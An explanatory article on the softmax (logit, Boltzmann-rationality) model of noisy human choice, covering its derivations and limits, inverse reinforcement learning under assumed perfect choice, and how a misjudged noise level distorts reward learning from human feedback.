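# Softmax noise in models of human choice, and what goes wrong when people are assumed to choose perfectly

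## How the softmax rule describes imperfect choice

The softmax rule gives the probability that a person picks each of several options, based on how much the person values them. Better options get higher probabilities, but none is certain to be picked. Economists call the rule the logit model and use it to forecast what people will buy or how they will travel to work. Researchers in artificial intelligence, who often call it Boltzmann rationality, use it to infer the reward that would explain observed behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning.

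Both groups need a formula like this because nobody can observe preferences directly. An observer sees only choices, and inferring what a person wants from them requires an assumption about how wants lead to choices. People plainly make mistakes, so an observer who makes the simplest assumption, that people always choose the option they value most, has to interpret every mistake as a preference. The softmax rule is the standard way to allow for mistakes, and how well it works depends on what those mistakes really are.

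### Utility, noise and odds

Take a diner, Ana, who eats out once a week at either a noodle bar or a pizzeria. Her utility for each is a number that stands for how much she values eating there: say 1 for the noodle bar and 0 for the pizzeria. Under the softmax rule, the probability of each choice is proportional to e^(alpha × utility), where e is the constant 2.718… and alpha is a noise parameter that sets how reliably she picks the better place. Written out:

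P(noodle bar) = e^(alpha × 1) / (e^(alpha × 1) + e^(alpha × 0))

With alpha = 1 this comes to 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. In the other 27% of weeks Ana eats pizza, though her utilities are the same as ever. (If she can't be sure how good a meal will be, her expected utility, the average over the possible meals weighted by their probabilities, goes into the formula instead.)

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the denominators, so the odds of choosing the first over the second are e^(alpha × utility difference). Franke and Degen treat this as the key to the rule in *The softmax function*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists. If alpha is 1, a utility difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. A difference of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of choosing the better of two options.

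Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the noise parameter as alpha, though many others write beta. At alpha = 0 every exponent is zero, so the utilities have no effect and Ana is equally likely to choose either option. As alpha grows towards infinity, the probability that she chooses the better option approaches 1, however small its advantage, and this limit is noiseless optimality. The table gives the probability of choosing the better of two options at four settings.

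| Utility difference | alpha = 0 | alpha = 1 | alpha = 5 | alpha = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 62% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility between the options, so adding 10 to both of Ana's utilities doesn't change them. Multiplying both utilities by 10 while dividing alpha by 10 doesn't change them either, so an observer can infer only the product of alpha and utility from her choices.

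A person who follows the rule often makes small mistakes and rarely makes big ones. At alpha = 1, when Ana's two options differ in value by 0.1, she picks the worse one almost half the time, but her average loss is only 0.05 per choice. When they differ by 3, she seldom picks the worse one, and her average loss is 0.14. Of these three examples, her average loss is largest, at 0.27, when the options differ by 1.

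With only two options, softmax rarely picks a much worse one, but it picks bad options more often as their number grows. Suppose the noodle bar is worth 3 to Ana and the town has twenty other places worth 0 each. She visits the noodle bar about 20 times as often as any one of the others, but together they get about half of her visits.

The rule also gives Ana the same error rate for a given difference in value, however good the options are overall. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, imagines someone who picks the better option 90% of the time when the two are worth 0 and 1, but only 60% of the time when they are worth 100 and 101. A person might plausibly do this if they stop paying attention once all the options are good. No single alpha can produce both rates, because the difference is 1 in both cases. Ke proves that softmax is the special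 case, within a wider family of models of mistakes, in which proneness to error stays constant as utility rises.

### The trouble with duplicates

Under the softmax rule, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on those two, so they stay the same whatever other options are available. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is convenient because an analyst can add or remove options without recalculating the odds among the rest, but it also leads to predictable errors.

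Suppose a second pizzeria, identical to the first, opens next door to it. Under the softmax rule, the odds of Ana choosing the noodle bar over either pizzeria must be 2.7 to 1, so she chooses the noodle bar 58% of the time and each pizzeria 21% of the time. The new pizzeria lowers the noodle bar's share by 15 percentage points, even though it offers her nothing new. If she doesn't care which pizzeria she eats at, she should still choose the noodle bar 73% of the time and split the remaining 27% between the pizzerias.

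The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. In the textbook version, commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and then the company adds a second bus, painted red. Betancourt (2026) works through this example in *Discrete Choice Modeling* and notes that the predicted loss of drivers would be reasonable if the extra bus cut waiting times, but not if it offered exactly the same ride. The economist Daniel McFadden's survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), instead uses a pony and two bicycles that differ in colour.

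The same problem distorts preferences inferred from choices. If Ana splits her visits 73%, 13.5% and 13.5%, an observer who applies the softmax rule sees odds of about 5.4 to 1 for noodles over either pizzeria, and concludes that the noodle bar is better by 1.7 when the true difference is 1. The error is systematic, so more data will not help. The usual fix is the nested logit model, which puts similar options in groups and has the person choose a group and then a member of it, though someone has to decide which options count as similar.

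### Where the formula comes from

Softmax has several independent derivations, and they matter because each comes with a different story about why people err.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce took independence of irrelevant alternatives as an axiom. It follows that each option has a positive scale value and that people choose it with probability proportional to that value. If the scale value is e^(alpha × utility), the result is softmax.

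Random utility is an older idea, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each time Ana chooses, a new random shock raises or lowers the utility of each restaurant, and she goes wherever the total is higher. Thurstone assumed that the shocks follow a bell curve. McFadden showed that if they are independent and all follow what is now called the Gumbel distribution (lopsided, with a longer tail on the high side), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. The spread of the shocks is 1/alpha, so bigger shocks mean a smaller alpha. Franke and Degen point out that the Gumbel distribution is a rather specific assumption about the noise.

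In a retrospective for Access Magazine, McFadden described a public test of the model, which used surveys of individual travellers to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and in 1975 the figure was 6.2%. But the team had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus, so its forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons". This is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what people value than for a transport planner. Any model can predict that a daily smoker will have another cigarette, but that doesn't reveal that the smoker wishes to quit.

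A third argument for softmax assumes much less about the mind. Suppose an observer knows that three options have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that a person's choices average 0.75 in utility. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. Softmax is the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. In Franke and Degen's example, it assigns the options about 12%, 27% and 62%, with alpha at 1.67. Other patterns with the same average are less even in ways the observer's information doesn't support. On this argument, softmax reflects the observer's ignorance about what causes the errors. That is a reason to start with softmax, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

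The most recent derivation, in Pitis's *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), requires that better options be more likely to be chosen and that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. With three options A, B and C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. So the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. With only two options, as in Ana's choice between two restaurants, this constraint doesn't arise, and many S-shaped curves besides softmax meet both requirements. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents, while Luce wanted to describe people.

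### Errors or changing tastes

The shocks in the random utility story can mean two different things. Ana may be misjudging, so that noodles are better for her every week and she chooses wrongly in 27% of weeks. Or her tastes may change, so that pizza really would please her more in 27% of weeks, which economists call a taste shock. The probabilities are identical, so no record of her weekly choices can separate the two readings. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. A friend who always steers her to the noodle bar does her a favour if choosing pizza is an error, but if it is a taste shock, the friend leaves her with the meal she likes less about one week in four.

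Mestieri and Norris (2026), in *Equivalent Logit Choice Probabilities from Optimization and Randomization*, prove that two groups of people can have the same softmax choice probabilities but different welfare. One group chooses the best option after a Gumbel shock, and the other randomises subject to a minimum average utility. The randomisers are strictly worse off because only the optimisers pick an option on the days when it suits them best.

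How people choose between menus can show whether their tastes shift or they make errors, and Ke builds a theory on this. Suppose Ana must first choose between a street with only the noodle bar and a street with both restaurants. If her tastes shift, the second restaurant is worth having because she can go there on days when she wants pizza. At alpha = 1, the street with both is then worth 1.31 to her and the street with only noodles 1.00 (taking the shocks to average zero). If she instead makes errors and knows it, the pizzeria only gives her a chance to choose wrongly. The street with both is then worth 0.73, so she should prefer the street with only noodles.

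If softmax noise is read as error, improving an option can make a menu worse, as Ke also points out. If the pizzeria were dreadful, with a utility of −3, Ana would almost never go there by mistake, and the street with both places would be worth 0.93. If the pizzeria's utility rose to 0, she would go there by mistake often enough to lower the street's value to 0.73.

A third reading does not require anyone to choose randomly. McFadden notes that one person who draws new tastes at each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each choosing once. If 27 of a hundred diners are in the pizzeria, they may be the 27 who prefer pizza.

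### From choices back to preferences

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer utilities from choices. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the choices (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of those choices if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). The softmax rule gives the likelihood. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Ana values the noodle bar 1 more than the pizzeria or 1 less, and takes alpha to be 1. Each noodle dinner multiplies the odds that she prefers noodles by e, about 2.718, and each pizza dinner divides them by the same number. After three noodle dinners and one pizza dinner, the odds are e^2, about 7.4 to 1, so the observer is 88% sure that she prefers noodles. The pizza dinner makes the observer less confident but doesn't rule out that preference. The same method works when more is unknown.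 Evans and colleagues put a prior over the person's utilities, noise parameter, beliefs and biases, and infer all of them together.

### When time alone changes the choice

Some departures from the best choice are systematic, and the bias that comes up most often in this field concerns time. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, many people take the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same people may prefer to wait for the $110. If they then take the $100 when day 30 arrives, they are time-inconsistent, because they abandoned their plan without learning anything new. Standard economic theory rules this out. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes it as assuming that, without new information, a person will rank her options in the future just as she does now.

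Hyperbolic discounting produces the reversal by giving an outcome at delay d a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means a more impatient person. If k is 1 and d is in days, today the $100 keeps its full value and tomorrow's $110 counts as $55, so Ana takes the $100. From a month away, the two count as $3.23 and $3.44, so she plans to wait. She changes her mind once the $100 is fewer than nine days away. A k of 1 is unrealistically steep for money, but it keeps the sums easy. If she instead cut the value by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, the extra day would reduce the value by the same proportion now as in a month, and she would never switch.

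An observer can't simply take the right discount rate from published studies. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reviewed three decades of experiments and found "spectacular variation" in the rates that different studies implied.

The formula doesn't specify whether Ana foresees her change of mind. If she is naive, she plans as if her later self will weigh things as she does today, so she expects to collect the $110 and is surprised when she takes the $100 on the thirtieth day. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will take the $100, and she would accept an offer to lock in the $110 a month ahead, perhaps even pay for it. Evans and colleagues model both types by using discounted utilities in the softmax rule. The naive agent plans as if the delay at each later choice will be counted from today, while the sophisticated agent correctly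 expects the delay to reset to zero at each later choice. Both agents are still noisy as well as biased.

Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, analysed people who must do something exactly once and can choose when. Naive people, who don't foresee their own lapses in self-control, put the task off if it is unpleasant now and beneficial later, and do it too soon if it is pleasant now. Sophisticated people, who do foresee their lapses, procrastinate less but do pleasant tasks even sooner, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today.

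A sophisticated person who pays to remove the $100 resembles Ke's error-prone diner who prefers the street with one restaurant. Both want fewer options, one for fear of temptation and the other for fear of making a mistake. Taking the $100 on the thirtieth day is similarly ambiguous, because a patient person with a low alpha would also sometimes take it by accident. The pattern of choices across dates distinguishes the two explanations, since random error doesn't depend on how near the money is, while hyperbolic discounting tips the choice towards the $100 only when it is close. An observer who sees Ana choose only once, on the thirtieth day, can't make that comparison.

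## A demonstrator assumed never to err: preferences as a set of exact constraints

An observer who assumes noiseless optimality, with alpha at infinity, leaves no room for mistakes. Under any hypothesis about the person's utilities, an observed choice then has a probability of 1 if the hypothesis puts the chosen option on top, and 0 if it puts another option higher. (The assumption doesn't settle what the person does when two options tie.)

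With probabilities like these, Bayes' rule permanently eliminates every hypothesis that gave the observed choice a probability of 0 and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Each choice becomes an inequality between utilities, and the observer keeps the set of utilities that satisfy all the inequalities.

### One fork, one inequality

Suppose a walker reaches a fork in the road. A reward R1 lies one step to the left and a reward R2 lies three steps to the right, and the walker can have only one of them. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so from the fork the left reward is worth 0.9 × R1 and the right one 0.9³ × R2, or 0.729 × R2. The walker goes left. If the walker never errs, then

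0.9 × R1 ≥ 0.729 × R2, which simplifies to R1 ≥ 0.81 × R2

So the choice doesn't show that the walker values R1 more than R2. The walker could value R1 up to 19% less and still choose it because it is closer.

Now suppose that at another fork R2 is one step away and R1 is four steps away, and the walker goes to R2. This gives R2 ≥ 0.729 × R1. If both rewards are positive, R1 must be worth between 0.81 and 1.37 times as much as R2. An observer who began by treating all pairs of values between 0 and 1 as equally likely has now ruled out about 77% of them, and the remaining 23% are still equally likely. Watching the walker repeat these two choices a hundred times would add nothing, because the walker would be certain to make them under any of the remaining pairs. Only a fork with different distances could narrow the range.

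### Ng and Russell's linear program

Most tasks involve many choices, and researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a discount factor. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards would make an observed policy optimal, for an observer who knows the process but not the reward.

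To keep the formula short, number the actions in each state so that action 1 is always the one the demonstrator takes. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and γ the discount factor. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The value of being in a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

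V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. A demonstrator who never errs takes action 1 only if no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. That means P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

With n states and k actions, this gives n × (k − 1) inequalities. The matrix multiplying R depends only on the environment and the observed policy, so the observer computes it once, and every inequality is linear in the unknown rewards.

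The general version also allows for explanations that the simple fork left out. If the two stretches of road on the right have rewards of their own, x and y, then the walker's left turn shows that R1 ≥ x + 0.9y + 0.81 × R2. The walker may like R1, or the road to R2 may be muddy.

A candidate reward either fits these constraints exactly or doesn't, but they rarely single out one reward. The all-zero reward always fits, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that every finite problem falls into one of three groups. In the first, only the all-zero reward fits. In the second, other rewards fit too, but none makes the demonstrator's action strictly best in every state. In the third, some rewards do make it strictly best in every state, and infinitely many rewards fit even if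 those that differ only in scale count as the same.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell add preferences of their own, which they call "natural heuristics". Their method solves this linear program:

- **maximise** the sum, over all states, of the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action, minus λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes
- **subject to** the inequalities above, with every reward between −Rmax and Rmax

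The gap term favours rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly right. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. Without the cap Rmax, the program could keep enlarging the gap by scaling up all the rewards.

The fork shows how much these additions matter. With the value of the road fixed at zero and Rmax set to 1, the gap is R1 − 0.81 × R2. With λ = 0, the program returns R1 = 1 and R2 = −1, so the observer would conclude that the walker dislikes the right-hand reward as strongly as they like the left-hand one. With λ = 0.9, it returns R1 = 1 and R2 = 0, and with any λ above 1 it returns zero for both. All of these satisfy the walker's inequality. R1 = R2 = 1 also satisfies it, and describes a walker who likes both rewards equally and took the nearer one, but the program does not return this solution for any value of λ.

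### Order without strength

Suppose Ana, the diner from the previous section, never errs. Her town now has a curry house as well as the noodle bar and the pizzeria, and she goes to the noodle bar every week. Utilities of 3 for noodles, 2 for pizza and 0 for curry fit this record, and so do 3, 0 and 2. If the noodle bar closes for a week and she goes to the pizzeria, the observer learns the full order, but still can't tell whether she likes pizza nearly as much as noodles or barely more than curry.

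This matters when someone has to choose for Ana under uncertainty. Suppose a friend can either book the pizzeria or put her name down for a table that is equally likely to be at the noodle bar or the curry house. If her utilities are 3, 2 and 0, the pizzeria is better, by 2 to 1.5. If they are 3, 1 and 0, the gamble is better, by 1.5 to 1. Her choices between restaurants, even with no errors, are equally consistent with both sets of utilities.

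In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove what an observer can learn about a person's reward function by seeing them compare every possible pair of action sequences. If the comparisons contain no errors, the observer can at best learn the reward up to a positive scaling factor. In some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero would produce the same comparisons. If the person makes softmax errors with a known alpha, the observer can learn the exact reward of every possible step.

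A person who never errs can still reveal strength of preference, but only by making trade-offs. The walker did so at the two forks, where the distances showed how much walking each reward was worth. Ana would do so if the observer offered her the gamble directly and varied the odds until she switched. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free choices between gambles determine the total reward of each sequence of actions, up to a choice of zero and unit. This is the result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used such choices to define utility in the 1940s.

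### What errors add

Suppose Ben eats out ten times and chooses Italian seven times and French three times. If he never errs, each Italian dinner shows that Italian is at least as good for him as French, and each French dinner shows the reverse, so the observer must conclude that he is indifferent. The seven-to-three split then carries no information, and neither would a split of 700 to 300, because an indifferent person could divide the dinners in any way.

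Under the softmax rule, the split is the most informative part of the record. The odds of Italian over French equal e^(alpha × utility difference), and the observed odds are 7 to 3, so the best estimate is

alpha × utility difference = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

We can infer how strong Ben's preference is from how often he errs, which we couldn't do if he never erred. If he cared much more about the difference, he would have eaten French less often.

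As with Ana's weekly choices, the observer can estimate only the product of alpha and the utility difference, so Ben's Italian–French difference could be 0.85 with an alpha of 1, or 0.17 with an alpha of 5. The product is still enough to compare his preferences with each other. If he chooses Italian over Thai by 49 to 9, the logarithm of the odds is 1.69, so the Italian–Thai difference is about twice the Italian–French one, whatever his alpha, provided that it is the same in both cases.

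How often people choose each option isn't enough to compare Ben's preferences with someone else's. If Ana splits her dinners nine to one, she may care more than he does, or she may choose more carefully, which means a higher alpha. An even split is an exception because alpha drops out. If Ben divides his dinners evenly between an Italian meal at €30 and a French one at €20, the Italian meal must be worth €10 more to him at any alpha above zero.

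An observer can allow for errors and still calculate exactly. Suppose the observer considers three utility differences for Ben (−1, 0 and 1) and three values of alpha (0.5, 1 and 2), and starts by treating all nine combinations as equally likely. For each one, the observer computes the probability of seven Italian and three French dinners, then divides each by the total. The result is a 60% chance that Ben prefers Italian, 36% that he is indifferent and 4% that he prefers French.

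Approximation is necessary when there are too many hypotheses to list. The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir (2007) uses softmax likelihoods to assign a probability to every candidate reward function. It explores the candidates by a random walk and must compute the best course of action for each one it visits.

### What unlimited data would reveal

Skalse and colleagues consider an observer who knows the demonstrator's complete policy, so there is no sampling uncertainty. If the demonstrator is optimal and sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best, the observer learns only which actions are best in each state. Changing the reward without changing those best actions does not affect the behaviour.

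If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with a known alpha, only two kinds of change to the reward leave its choices unaffected. The first moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, a lottery ticket that pays 10 or nothing with equal chances leads to the same choices as a sure payment of 5. The second, potential shaping, adds payments that always cancel out. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a café pays visitors 9 for arriving, then charges them 1 for each further step they stay and 10 when they leave. However long a visitor stays, the charges are worth 9 at the moment of arrival, so the scheme gives nobody a reason to go in or stay away.

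Neither kind of change affects how good one policy is compared with another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that softmax behaviour reveals how the demonstrator would rank every possible policy in that environment. Optimal behaviour reveals only which policies rank highest, unless the task has just one state and two actions.

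For example, if Ana's utilities for noodles, pizza and curry are 1, 0 and −1 and her alpha is 1, she goes to the three restaurants in about 67%, 24% and 9% of weeks. From her visits to the other two restaurants, an observer can infer that she prefers pizza to curry, and so where she should go when the noodle bar closes. If she never erred, she would go to the noodle bar every week, and the observer couldn't infer this.

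In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that other departures from rationality can also be informative. In all three test environments, a robot learned more about the reward from some irrational people than from perfectly rational ones. One example is a short-sighted person whose actions change with the reward in a situation where a rational person would act the same way regardless. But the robot had the correct model of each person's irrationality, which a real observer would have to obtain.

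These guarantees also depend on using the reward in the environment where the observer learned it. Suppose the observer in the café example mistakes the café's cancelling payments for something people value, and gives that reward to a machine with a discount factor of 0.5. The charges for staying are then worth only 1 on arrival, against a payment of 9, so the machine heads straight for the café. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, even a tiny change in the discount factor can leave the learned reward as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows.

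One remedy is to collect more varied data. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied demonstrators who get a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which leads to a close relative of softmax behaviour. An observer who sees them pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. This result assumes ordinary exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result for agents who discount hyperbolically.

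### When the model of choice is wrong

The two assumptions also differ in how they fail. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes softmax choice with the wrong alpha still ranks policies correctly, given unlimited data. Because of the scale problem, a wrong alpha multiplies all the inferred utilities by the same number, which doesn't change their order. Even if the demonstrator doesn't follow the softmax rule, the observer will identify the best policy as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

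They also prove that the assumption of optimal choice tolerates no error of any kind. An observer who assumes optimality takes the demonstrator's actions to be the best ones. If they aren't, the observer reaches the wrong answer, and more data of the same sort will only reinforce it.

### One slip

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that a person prefers A to B by 2 units of utility and a 10% chance that the person prefers B to A by 2 units. The observer then sees the person choose B once.

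Under the softmax rule, someone who prefers B is e^(2 × alpha) times as likely to choose B as someone who prefers A is. The observer multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by that number. At alpha = 1 the odds become 7.39 to 9, a probability of 0.45 that the person prefers B. The table shows the same calculation at other values of alpha, and the result if the person then chooses A twice.

| alpha | Chance that someone who prefers A picks B | Probability of "prefers B" after one B | Probability of "prefers B" after one B and two As |
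|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.9996 | 0.000005 |
| infinity | 0 | 1 | undefined |

At alpha = 5, the observer treats a slip as a 1-in-22,000 event and so becomes almost certain that the person prefers B. If the person's alpha is really 1, slips happen 12% of the time, and the observer has made a bad mistake. But the next choice of A divides the odds by 22,000 and restores the original belief, and the one after that pushes the probability close to zero. (With only a few choices to go on, a wrong alpha can still do real harm, as the experiments in the next section show.)

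If the softmax rationality parameter is infinite, a single choice of B sets the probability of "prefers A" to exactly 0, and no later evidence can raise it, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. If the person then chooses A, the only surviving hypothesis, "prefers B", also gives that choice a probability of 0, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. A person who prefers A but chooses B by mistake 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred choices, so collecting more data makes the breakdown more likely.

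### Why anyone assumes perfect choice

The most practical reason to assume a demonstrator never errs is that it takes less computation. The matrix that multiplies R in Ng and Russell's inequalities has to be computed only once, after which a linear program finds an answer quickly. Softmax inference for a long task is harder because the likelihood depends on how good each action would be under each candidate reward, so the whole planning problem must be solved again for every candidate. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call this approach feasible only for small problems.

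Sometimes the observer also doesn't need to know what the demonstrator wants. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) study a machine that learns a task such as driving from an expert. Their method performs nearly as well as the expert even if it never recovers the expert's true reward. When the demonstrator is highly skilled, the task is simple and the machine will work in the same environment, treating the demonstrations as optimal does little harm. Any reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal will do, unless it is degenerate, like the all-zero reward, which makes every behaviour optimal.

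Economists have a different reason for assuming perfect choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers buy, without appeal to what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. This approach, called revealed preference, uses the same kind of inequality as Ng and Russell's, and its main advantage is that data can refute it. A shopper who buys basket A when B is affordable, and later buys B when A costs less, can't be maximising any fixed utility function under which more is better. The softmax rule gives every possible sequence of choices some probability, so no sequence can strictly contradict it if the observer may set alpha as low as they like. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that "noise" is too easy an excuse.

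A person who looks inconsistent may also be choosing perfectly given mistaken beliefs. Daptardar and colleagues assume that animals act optimally according to their own internal model of the world, which may differ from the real one. In their test task, an agent must steer through a virtual landscape to a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears, while tracking its own movement from unreliable visual cues. An agent that misjudges its speed will stop in the wrong place, and an observer who ignores the misjudgement might conclude that it didn't want the firefly. Their method recovered the internal models of simulated agents as accurately as the data allowed. They note that inferring beliefs and rewards together has no unique answer in general, so the observer has to restrict the possibilities in advance.

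These arguments work best for copying a skilled performance or testing whether a set of choices is consistent, and are much weaker for learning the preferences of an ordinary person who makes mistakes. If the walker takes the left fork 99 times and the right fork once, the inequalities can all hold only if R1 = 0.81 × R2, which means the walker was indifferent between the forks. A version of the linear program in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) keeps such cases solvable by replacing the strict constraints with a penalty for violating them, which gives up the assumption that the demonstrator never errs.

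An observer can also go wrong when a person's choices don't contradict each other. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with faulty models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers a person's goals from what they type on a laptop. The person keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. The resets are all consistent with one another, so the inequalities have a solution, and the program may conclude that the person wants to reset passwords. With softmax noise, the program could treat one reset as a mistake, but it would have trouble explaining forty resets that way.

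## Human feedback read with the wrong noise level

Softmax noise lets an observer discount a mistake, but someone has to decide how heavily by setting alpha. If the people who train a machine on human feedback set alpha wrong because they misjudge how reliable that feedback is, the machine ends up pursuing the wrong goal.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers tune chatbots by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which begins with people comparing answers. A person reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model then learns to give every answer a number, r, so that

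P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−alpha × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the softmax rule for two options. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. Each pick pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's reward down, with a force equal to alpha times the probability the formula gave to the rejected answer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

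Robots can learn from comparisons in the same way. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated arm carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The reward is a weighted sum of four features: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. A human judge watches two movements and says which is better, and the robot updates its beliefs about the weights. It then picks the next pair of movements to learn as much as possible from the answer.

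Developers usually set alpha to 1 for everyone. Because of the scale problem, a wrong alpha only rescales a reward model's rewards if the true alpha is constant, but differences in alpha between people or comparisons distort them. Methods for teaching robots usually restrict the scale of the rewards more. Merker and colleagues cap the overall size of the weights, and other methods start from a prior over the size of the rewards. Under these restrictions, a wrong alpha changes the rewards the robot learns when it has only a few answers.

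### Measuring alpha before using it

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, tests whether the usual default noise level is good enough. The experiments use small grid worlds in which the colour of a square determines its reward, and a robot has to infer which colours a person likes. The robot considers 1,000 candidate reward functions, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

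A person can give the robot feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or saying when the robot should have stopped. In a calibration phase before the real task, the researchers tell the person what to value and see how well the feedback matches. They use four randomly chosen reward functions, ask for feedback five times on each, and choose the alpha that makes the feedback most probable. The robot then gets five pieces of feedback about a reward it doesn't know.

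The experiment compared this calibrated robot with a default robot that assumed an alpha of 1 and a third that knew the true alpha. Each was scored on regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the real one. With simulated people who followed the softmax rule, the calibrated robot did about as well as the one that knew the true alpha. The default robot did significantly worse when the simulated people were much noisier than an alpha of 1 implies, but its disadvantage was much smaller when they were more reliable than that.

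A user study with seven people, aged 21 to 58, gave similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers made demonstrating harder by giving the controls slippery dynamics. To test each reward function, they fitted alpha on the other four. Fitting helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small and used a toy environment, and few people outside a laboratory will agree to pursue an assigned goal so that a robot can measure their error rate. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that estimating alpha in practice remains an open question.

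The largest gain in the user study came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that the robot learns more from demonstrations when alpha is high and more from comparisons when alpha is low, even if alpha is the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstration can be very informative because the person picks one route out of all the possible ones. But a person with a low alpha picks almost at random, and the robot learns little about the reward from many of those routes. A comparison offers only two routes, and the robot can choose a pair that will be informative. A robot with the wrong alpha therefore misinterprets the feedback and also asks for the wrong kind.

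### Why too little noise costs more than too much

Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the books on the desk put away or left out. The two possibilities are equally likely, and either way the owner's utilities for the two outcomes differ by 1. The owner answers five relevant comparisons. The robot can then act on its best guess, which gains 1 if the guess is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, or do nothing, which gains 0. Acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing only if the robot's posterior probability for its guess is above 75%.

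The table gives the average result for a careless owner (alpha of 0.5) and a careful one (alpha of 2) when the robot assumes each of these alphas.

| Owner's true alpha | Robot assumes 0.5 | Robot assumes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A robot loses 0.06 on average when it mistakes the careful owner for a careless one, and 0.28 when it makes the opposite mistake. A robot that assumes an alpha of 2 acts on any majority, even three answers to two, because it calculates that such a majority is right 88% of the time. But the careless owner's majority is wrong 28% of the time. A robot that assumes an alpha of 0.5 acts only when at least four of the five answers agree. The careful owner gives at least four correct answers 89% of the time, so the robot loses little by requiring four.

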